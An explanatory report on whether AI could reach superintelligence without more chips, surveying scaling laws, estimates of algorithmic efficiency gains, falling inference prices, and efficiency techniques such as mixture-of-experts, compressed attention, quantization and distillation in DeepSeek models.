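# How AI could approach superintelligence without more hardware: efficient algorithms, longer reasoning and automated research

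## What drives AI progress besides more hardware?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced over the past decade through several kinds of improvement at once. Developers buy more computer chips every year and chip makers sell better ones, which is called hardware scaling. Researchers also find methods that get more capability out of the same amount of calculation, and since late 2024 the leading developers have let their models work longer on a question before answering it. These other improvements could in principle continue without hardware scaling, but how far is disputed. The answer bears on whether AI could reach superintelligence (roughly, the ability to outdo large organisations of humans across a very broad range of cognitive tasks) if government restrictions or shortages of money, electricity or chip factories limited the supply of chips.

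### Training, inference and compute

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pretraining, the model predicts enormous quantities of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training is all the training that comes later. Developers may show the model good examples of the work they want, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens the behaviour that led to success. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer and issue the reward without human help. Inference is running the trained model, for instance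 to plan a trip for someone.

Researchers measure the compute used for training and inference in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common approximation is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The largest model in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a comparison of training methods, had about 2.4 billion parameters, excluding those that encode its vocabulary, and was trained on 52 billion tokens. By this approximation, its training took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP.

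That is a small run by industry standards. The largest known run, which trained xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 10^15 useful operations a second. At that rate, the Grok 4 run would take about 16,000 years on one H100, or about two months on 100,000 of them.

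### What a scaling law describes

Developers pay for runs of this size because the benefit of extra compute has been fairly predictable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of language models, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. They found that loss falls as a power of model size, of the amount of data and of training compute, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. The textbook form, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is

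L(C) = L∞ + k × C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, k is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly loss falls.

If the floor is zero and α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11% drop. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, because 2^(1/0.05) is 2^20. Returns therefore diminish steeply but smoothly.

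The exponent in this example is realistic, but the data do not determine it precisely. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports an exponent of 0.048 from fits with a floor close to zero, and 0.074 from fits that let the floor rise to about 1. The two curves nearly coincide over most of the range of the experiments. A million times beyond that range, at about the scale of Grok 4, the low-floor curve implies a loss near 1.3 and the high-floor curve a loss near 1.6, a difference equivalent to more than a factor of ten in compute. Scaling laws summarize experiments over a limited range, so extrapolating them far beyond it is uncertain.

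Loss is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do, since a reduction of a few percent may correspond to a large or a small change in capability. Time horizon is one way to connect the two. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their training methods and differ mainly in compute. Time horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They do not consider this decisive, since it rests on only two families, but it suggests that small reductions in loss can accompany severalfold increases in the length of task a model can complete.

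### Effective compute as a product of three factors

Two developers who use the same number of FLOP can end up with models of different quality. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute is needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Researchers' measurements of it include gains from better data as well as better algorithms. A new method that reaches the old result with a third of the compute helps a developer about as much as tripling the number of chips. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency.

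*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, breaks the yearly growth of effective compute into three factors. Better hardware has raised compute per dollar by about 1.5x a year for six decades. Investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5x a year over the last decade. Algorithmic efficiency has improved by about 3x a year. The product is 11.25x a year, which the report rounds down to 10x.

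Measured by logarithms, since the factors multiply, efficiency accounts for about 45% of the growth in effective compute, spending for 38% and better chips for 17%, so slightly more than half comes from hardware. If hardware stopped growing but efficiency kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 3x a year instead of about 10x. Over a decade, it would grow by a factor of about 59,000 instead of ten billion.

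Those figures are less exact than they look. Genewein and colleagues stress that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound, though compute per dollar is perhaps the least uncertain. Even this trend is uneven over short periods. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, but it barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

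The spending factor depends on whose spending we count. The cost of training frontier models, the most capable of their time, grows about 3.5x a year, while Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists growth in compute spending of 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Spending growth has to slow at some point, whatever happens to chip technology. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and ten more years of growth at even 2.5x a year would bring that to about $380 trillion, well above the present output of the world economy.

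Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of the three. Genewein and colleagues give 3x a year but also cite a newer estimate of about 6x. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists published estimates from 3x to 60x, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports direct observations from 2x to 400x, though its authors consider the method quite unreliable. This uncertainty matters more without hardware growth, because efficiency is then the only factor left. Over five years, effective compute would grow 32-fold at 2x a year, 243-fold at 3x and nearly 7,800-fold at 6x.

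The factors in this product may not be independent. Researchers test new methods by training models, which takes chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the pace of algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. In their equations, if experimental compute stops growing, efficiency still improves, but its yearly growth rate falls towards zero. They call the assumption contestable, since a large supply of research labour, human or artificial, might make up for scarce experiments. If the assumption is right, one cannot remove the hardware factors from the product and expect the 3x to stay the same.

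### What a hardware stall could mean

Writers use phrases such as "no more hardware" for different situations. The strictest is a frozen stock, in which the world or one company keeps the chips it has and adds none. A milder case is constant yearly purchases, in which new chips keep arriving but each year's order is no bigger than the last. The mildest is slower growth, in which purchases still rise, but more slowly than before.

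The differences are large. If the stock of AI compute has been growing 2.5x a year, 60% of it is less than a year old, and repeating last year's purchases would add that same amount every year. The table shows the stock over five years under each assumption, ignoring chips that wear out.

| Assumption | Stock of compute after five years |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2.5x a year continues | 98x |
| Yearly spending stays constant and chips per dollar improve 1.5x a year | 13x |
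| Growth continues at about 1.6x a year, half the old rate on a logarithmic scale | 10x |
| Yearly purchases stay constant in both number and quality of chips | 4x |
| No new chips | 1x |

"Constant purchases" can therefore mean two things, with very different results. If developers buy the same number of unchanging chips each year, compute growth slows from 60% in the first year to 38% in the second and 27% in the third. If they spend the same amount each year and chips improve, compute keeps growing at a substantial rate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and more efficient algorithms would still cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

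Claims about progress without new chips should state what they assume about the chip supply. An argument that AI could improve itself on a fixed stock of chips is much bolder than a forecast of what happens if chip purchases merely level off. Whitfill and colleagues model the mildest case, using OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

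By late 2026 the stock of AI chips was still growing and purchases were still rising fast, so the question of what AI could do without more hardware is hypothetical. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from an exceptional peak of roughly 6x in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge. The signs of a further slowdown since 2024 were not statistically significant.

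### Superintelligence and the routes to it

Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to exceed large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat such a group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They limit the group's technology because humans with unlimited means could first build an ASI and then hand it the problem.

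This definition requires breadth. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, does not qualify, and neither does AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up under an outside force shows what an expensive AI run can achieve in mathematics, but even a series of such results in one field would not meet the definition. A single ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a system can qualify even if it is superintelligent only as a collective.

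The report describes four pathways from AGI to ASI. Developers could keep scaling up effective compute, model size and data. Researchers could find a new paradigm that departs sharply from pretraining a large network and then refining it. Many AGI systems could form a group far more capable than any member, much as a research institute outperforms a lone scientist. Or AI systems could take over more and more of AI research, so that each generation helps build a better one, a process known as recursive improvement.

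Genewein and colleagues expect that several of these pathways could happen together and reinforce one another. Scaling is the only one with a historical record that forecasters can fit a curve to, and it is also the one a hardware stall would affect most directly. A stall would affect the others too, because a million AI systems need chips to run on and an automated researcher needs chips for its experiments.

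### Needing less compute and using more

More efficient algorithms and longer reasoning can both make AI more capable without new chips. Discussions of "software progress" often treat them as the same thing, but efficiency reduces the compute needed for a given result, while longer reasoning uses more of the limited supply on each question.

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The compute this takes is part of its test-time compute, which is the inference compute spent on one question or task. If a company has enough chips to answer a million questions a day and its engineers make the model ten times as efficient, it can answer ten million questions a day on the same chips, or the original million with ten times as much reasoning on each. If it instead lengthens the reasoning tenfold with no gain in efficiency, the answers may be much better,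 but it can answer only 100,000 questions a day unless it takes chips away from training and research.

Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Part of that faster pace comes from better training methods, which developers could still use if the stock of chips were frozen. Another part comes from using more compute per answer, which developers with a fixed stock of chips could keep increasing only by serving fewer requests, doing less research or finding further gains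 in efficiency.

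## How fast is the computing needed for a given capability falling?

Published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about 3x to 60x, partly because researchers use different methods and measure different kinds of progress.

Researchers often report a halving time instead of a yearly factor. If the compute needed for a given result halves every 8 months, it falls by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year. Over five years, a 3x yearly fall compounds to 243x, and a 10x yearly fall compounds to 100,000x. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. After five years at the slower rate, training an equally capable model would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 24 days on 1,000 H100 chips. At the faster rate, it would take 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or two months on a single H100.

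### Following the cheapest model that reaches a score

The more direct of the two measurement methods starts with a fixed benchmark score. The researcher lists the models that reach it and keeps each one that used less training compute than any earlier model on the list. The rate of progress is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of these models' training compute against their release dates.

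Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score fell for models from 2023 to 2025. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The compute figures came from Epoch AI and the scores from an index that averages ten common benchmarks. The median rate across score levels was 16x a year, and an average with subjective weights was about 60x. Scher expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

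Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to the training compute needed falling about 40-fold a year. But it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers, so extra test-time compute offset some of the saving in training.

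The method is weak because each line passes through very few models, between two and eight in most of Scher's fits. The estimated rate was about 2x a year at one score level and 30,000x at another. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that rate would cut the compute needed by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, which is implausible. Grok 4 probably used more compute than it needed, and a line that starts from an inefficient model will be steep regardless of what researchers have discovered since.

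### Fitting performance to compute and date

The alternative is a statistical model that uses all the data at once and separates the benefit of extra compute from the benefit of a later date. The standard historical baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for predicting text from Wikipedia and from an older collection called Penn Treebank. Their preferred equation is, in simplified notation,

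L = A / (N × e^(aT))^α + B / (D × e^(bT))^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the time in years. A, B, α and β are constants. The terms e^(aT) and e^(bT) treat better methods as if they multiplied the parameters and the data. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, efficiency grows at the rate a + b.

In the fit, the computing needed for a given capability halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.4x), the source of the "about 3x" figure that many later works repeat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly the same interval, 2x to 6x. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5x and 64x. The 2.7x estimate covers only pretraining, and its data end before the first reasoning models.

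*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first places 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It then estimates how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models within a family. These models share a training recipe, so any difference in capability between them should come from compute. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, capability rises by an average of 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The paper subtracts the contribution of compute from the scores of frontier models and finds that the remainder rose by 0.297 units a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, it estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

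This result depends heavily on twelve Llama models. The first two families imply 5x and 4x a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20x (interval 7x to 50x). Extra compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so more of the general improvement counts as better methods in the calculation. The researchers could not explain the difference and trust the Llama 3.1 figure least.

A third analysis, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), covers far more models. It estimates how the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, vary with training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared across developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5x a year. The yearly figure is only a rough average, because the whole gain appeared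 between the first and second of the study's three periods.

In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI, first author on both the 2024 baseline and the benchmark-stitching study, surveyed this literature. Ho's best guess was that the computing needed for a given capability falls 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Unlike the baseline, this guess is meant to cover all training, including post-training.

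| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in training compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023, pretraining only | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.4x (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025, no reasoning models | about 3.5x | none for the yearly rate |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 179 models, with the effect of compute taken from 12 | 6x | 1x to 50x (across families) |
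| Ho's survey for Epoch AI | judgement based on published estimates | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |
| MIRI | cheapest models at each score, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x (80%, around a forecast of 20x) |

Ho argues that different approaches are unlikely to agree on "several times per year" by coincidence. This argument has some merit, but the approaches are less independent than they look because most of them use Epoch AI's data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly presents the near-agreement of three sources on halving times of six to eight months as encouraging. However, the three do not measure the same quantity, since one is the 2024 baseline, another is a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is about the cost of running models.

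Newer estimates for training are scarce. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, includes none after Ho's survey. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still derives its baseline partly from the 2024 figure and a 2022 estimate that the compute needed for image recognition halves every 9 months. The published rates therefore describe progress up to 2025 much better than progress during 2026.

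### How far off the estimates could be

The equation behind the 2024 baseline assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examined how differences in methods could bias the estimate. If developers with worse methods compensate by training on more data, their models will perform poorly for the amount of data they use, so the fitted equation will understate the benefit of data. It will therefore overstate how much of the improvement in models over the years came from better algorithms, which the equation represents by the date. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fitted equation will instead understate algorithmic progress.

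The error could be large. In Whitfill's simulations, a true growth rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% or 16.5%, depending on the direction of the correlation. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data, β in the equation above, at around 0.37, whereas the 2024 fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so a first pass suggests that the 2024 fit overstates the rate ninefold. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, 2.7x a year would become about 1.1x. Whitfill cautions that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, but Ho's survey calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

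Differences between developers are large enough to matter. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others, and that even within one developer, models near the top of the range were 41 times more efficient than those near the bottom. Their fit allows for a fixed advantage for each major developer, and the Llama comparison holds methods constant within each family, so both partly address Whitfill's problem, though they fall far short of an experiment that assigns compute at random.

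Training compute is itself often a guess, since the leading companies rarely publish it. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which is eight times the compute of the Grok 4 run, supposedly the largest known. If the true figure is lower, their analysis overstates how much compute contributed to GPT-4.5's performance. When they repeated the analysis without such estimates, they still found that scaling was the main source of progress at the frontier.

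Benchmarks add another bias, because developers can train for the skills that popular tests measure. Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism, since models generalize to some extent. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for doubt. It used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models also described later ones well. Only mathematical reasoning showed a steady advance. If efficiency were improving 10x a year on all tasks, the limits on the other benchmarks should have risen too.

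Memory for facts seems to have improved even less. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 models that anyone can download, released between 2023 and 2026, on factual questions. The newest models recalled about as much as the oldest ones of the same size, although scores on reasoning benchmarks rose quickly for a given size. The comparison is by model size, not training compute, but it shows that a single rate of progress can hide large differences between abilities.

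Missing data on post-training could bias the estimates in either direction. A study of pretraining alone understates progress because it leaves out gains from better reinforcement learning. Progress is overstated when a study uses the scores of finished models but counts only their pretraining compute, ignoring the large amount of compute used in post-training. Very few developers publish the data needed to resolve this. Anthropic has informally estimated post-training improvements at 3x a year, without giving its reasoning.

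### Catching up is easier than going first

The highest estimates in the table measure catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. MIRI says this explicitly. Frontier progress, which means reaching capabilities that no model has yet, can be much slower.

One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the original BERT model for about 3% of its training compute. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a new model and then 10^24 FLOP to train a small copy that is almost as good. By the usual accounting, the compute needed for that capability has fallen a hundredfold. But the company had to train the large model first, and the copy brings it no closer to a model better than both, except by freeing chips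 for other work.

Followers also know that the result is possible, and often roughly how the first developer achieved it. They also benefit from the enormous variation in efficiency between individual models. The model that reaches a score with the least compute is partly the luckiest or the most specialized, so the record will tend to fall as more developers try, even if typical methods don't improve. Consistent with this, Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5, while the smallest amount of compute that reached a modest score fell by a factor of 50 among major developers and by nearly 8,000 when they included small ones. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle in general and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so some followers may have caught up less than their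 scores suggest.

In this data set, training compute was the largest source of improvement at the frontier. It rose by a factor of about 5,000 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models of the first and last periods, and that increase alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. Shared progress and the developers' own methods added about a third as much as compute did, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which offset part of these gains.

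*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is more encouraging about progress without new chips than the study by Mertens and colleagues. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). The two studies differ partly because Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which set all the recent records on the Rosetta Stone scale. Adding ten reasoning models made the Mertens study's frontier results less dependent on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

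If the stock of chips is fixed, the frontier rate matters most. The evidence supports a rate of roughly 3x to 6x a year, or perhaps 10x if Ho is right about post-training. Rates of 16x to 60x describe how quickly others could reproduce what the leaders have already done.

### Why prices fall faster than compute

Running a model has also become cheaper, and the public data on this are better because companies publish their prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by about 5x to 10x a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling by 13x a year.

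The price of a given capability can fall without any reduction in computing, because sellers accept smaller profits or chips become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects. They looked at models with freely available parameters, which leave little room for high margins because any company can offer them, and then divided by the improvement in hardware. On a mock version of a mathematics competition, the price fell 11.7x a year for all models and 4.7x for the freely available ones, and adjusting for hardware left 3.3x. On graduate-level science questions, the corresponding figures were 5.3x, 4.6x and 3.2x, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x for the last. The price for the mathematics problems therefore fell about twice as fast as the price for the science questions, although the estimated gains in efficiency were almost the same.

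The figure of about 3x applies to models that offered good value. Across all freely available models, the hardware-adjusted cost of a given score on the science questions did not fall measurably. For software engineering, there was so little data that the interval includes rising prices.

Even the adjusted figure may include some hardware progress. Running a model depends on a chip's memory and connections to other chips, as well as its arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. The cost of a task can therefore fall even if the number of operations stays the same.

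Developers can also use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed to run a model. A small model that trains for longer, or on the outputs of a larger one, can match a big model that trained for less time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) found that the number of parameters needed for a given performance halves about every 3.3 months, or falls about 12-fold a year. A model with fewer parameters needs less compute for each token. But extra training compute offsets some of this saving, and a small model that writes a very long answer may use as much compute as a larger one that answers briefly.

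Although reaching a fixed score is getting cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks rose by between 3x and 18x a year. On the science questions, progress among the best-value models was only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant.

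## What makes a model cheaper to train and run?

Running a language model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. Training takes about six, because it also requires calculating how to adjust the parameters. Developers can therefore save compute by training on fewer tokens or by using fewer parameters for each token. They can also cut costs without reducing the number of FLOP, by making each operation cheaper or by keeping chips from idling while they wait for data.

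### Balancing model size against data

With a fixed training budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models to find the best balance. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they built to test it.

If N is the number of parameters and D = 20N is the number of training tokens, training compute is C = 6ND = 120N². The best model size is then N = √(C/120), so with a hundred times the compute, the best model has ten times the parameters and is trained on ten times the tokens.

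OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, using about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the rule, the same compute would have trained a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That model should predict text better than GPT-3 and need less than a third as much compute to generate each token.

Developers could correct this imbalance only once. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the correction came so late because it made little difference to small models and took many expensive training runs to find. Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

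### Using part of the model for each token

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a design from 2017 that passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately and usually holds most of the parameters.

A mixture-of-experts model splits the feed-forward step into many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the top few run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 384 experts in each layer and runs six of them for each token, plus one that always runs. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, or 3%, for each token.

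Byrnes puts the efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts designs at about 2x, or perhaps 3x for DeepSeek's refined version. V4-Pro is not 33 times as efficient, because a model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would be considerably better. The whole model also still has to fit in memory.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives a comparison that looks more dramatic. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. The elevenfold gap is about what we would expect, since DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and Llama uses 405 billion. But the models also differ in their data, attention and numerical precision, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of experts.

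### Cheaper attention and smaller caches

Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. To avoid repeating calculations, the model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"). In long texts the cache can fill a chip's fast memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once.

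DeepSeek-V4-Pro reduces both costs. In about half its layers, it merges every four tokens into one cache entry, which gives 250,000 entries for a text of a million tokens. For each new token, a scoring step that takes little compute picks the 1,024 most relevant entries. The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use them all. Nearby words matter most, so the model also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

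At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much compute per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2. The advantage disappears in short texts, where attention is a small part of the work, and V4-Pro probably needs more compute per token than V3.2 because it uses 49 billion parameters instead of 37 billion. More efficient attention therefore helps most with long documents, long reasoning and agents that work for hours.

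### Shorter numbers and faster writing

A computer can store each parameter with 16 bits, 8 bits, or as few as 4, which allow only 16 different values. Halving the number of bits halves the memory a model takes up and the data a chip has to move, and many chips also calculate faster with shorter numbers. V4-Pro would fill 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 0.8 terabytes at 4 bits, which DeepSeek uses for the experts. Such coarse rounding can damage a model, so DeepSeek simulates it during the last part of training to let the model adapt.

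These savings depend partly on hardware. On present chips, DeepSeek's 4-bit experts save memory but do not speed up the arithmetic, though future chips could make that arithmetic about a third more efficient. The savings are also limited because the number of bits can be halved only twice more, from 4 to 2 and then to 1.

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation. A language model normally produces one token at a time, and the chip must fetch billions of parameters from memory for each one, so its arithmetic units are often idle. With speculative decoding, a small network predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in a single pass. The main model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. If the small network predicts five tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, a pass yields 3.7 tokens on average instead of one.

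The technique saves time but uses more FLOP. In this example, the main model processes six positions to produce 3.7 tokens, which takes about 60% more arithmetic than usual. That is worthwhile when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but not when a chip is busy with many users. DeepSeek's latest version predicts how likely each guess is to be accepted and checks fewer guesses when the system is under heavy load.

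### Learning more from each token

During training, an optimiser determines how far each parameter moves after every batch of text. Adam, the usual choice, sets each parameter's step separately, based on that parameter's recent history. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a whole matrix of parameters as a unit. It adjusts the update so that the matrix changes by about the same amount in every direction, rather than mostly in a few. The summary page *modded-nanogpt by KellerJordan* reports a gain of about 1.5x, so Muon reaches the same result with about two-thirds of the data. A commenter on Byrnes's essay puts the gain at about 2x. DeepSeek uses Muon for most of V4's parameters.

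Better data can have a larger effect. DeepSeek removed poor machine translations and text written by weaker models from the data for its newest model, since these mostly repeat information already in the training data (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). Ho's survey for Epoch AI suggests that most of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may come from better data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars.

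Some of the new data are synthetic, meaning AI models wrote them. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek had models build programming tasks, each with a working environment and an automatic check. Other models then attempted the tasks, and another inspected the tasks for errors and loopholes. DeepSeek did not change its post-training algorithms and attributes essentially all the gains from post-training to better data and environments. Producing such data still takes inference compute, because models write, attempt and inspect the tasks.

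### Why distillation needs a better model first

Ordinary text shows a model only which token came next. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry much more information. If the teacher gives "car" 60% and "truck" 30%, the student learns that both were reasonable. This is a large part of why DistilBERT needed so little compute to come close to its teacher.

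DeepSeek uses a variant for V4. It first uses reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming. A single student model then generates its own answers, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards those of the relevant specialist. This combines the specialists' skills in one model.

The training signal in distillation measures how far the student differs from the teacher, and it falls to zero when the two agree. A student can end up broader than any one specialist teacher, or outperform its teacher by luck or through other training, but the signal doesn't reward it for doing so. Developers first have to create a capability with a larger model, more reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, and can then use distillation to reproduce it in a cheaper model.

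Byrnes considers distillation the main reason why the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls by about 3x a year. A commenter objected that distillation should bring a single jump, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that this is enough to keep the compute falling, because a better teacher produces a better student of the same size. For example, if a student needed 100 billion parameters to reach some score with last year's teacher, it might need only 40 billion with this year's. On this account, the savings continue only while the teachers improve, so distillation would soon bring few further savings if a chip shortage held back the largest models.

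### How DeepSeek combined the techniques

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, uses all of these techniques. It has 552 billion parameters, plus 196 billion in lookup tables that store information about short phrases and need very little arithmetic. Several layers share one cache, which DeepSeek stores at 4-bit precision. The main cache uses 890 bytes per token, a quarter as much as in V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models. A million tokens fit in 0.9 gigabytes. DeepSeek's first model would have needed about 390 gigabytes, nearly the memory of five H100 chips.

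The model also uses only 8 billion parameters per token to read a prompt, compared with 16 billion to write a response. All but the last 128 tokens of a prompt pass through only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers, and the later layers build their caches from the output of layer 20. This suits agents, which read far more than they write. Some of these shortcuts are approximations, but DeepSeek found that they barely affected answer quality.

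The table compares the three models before post-training. The compute figures are rough estimates from the six-FLOP rule, and they leave out attention.

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, without lookup tables | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion | 552 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 13 billion | 49 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing |
| Training tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion | 45 trillion |
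| Pretraining compute | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
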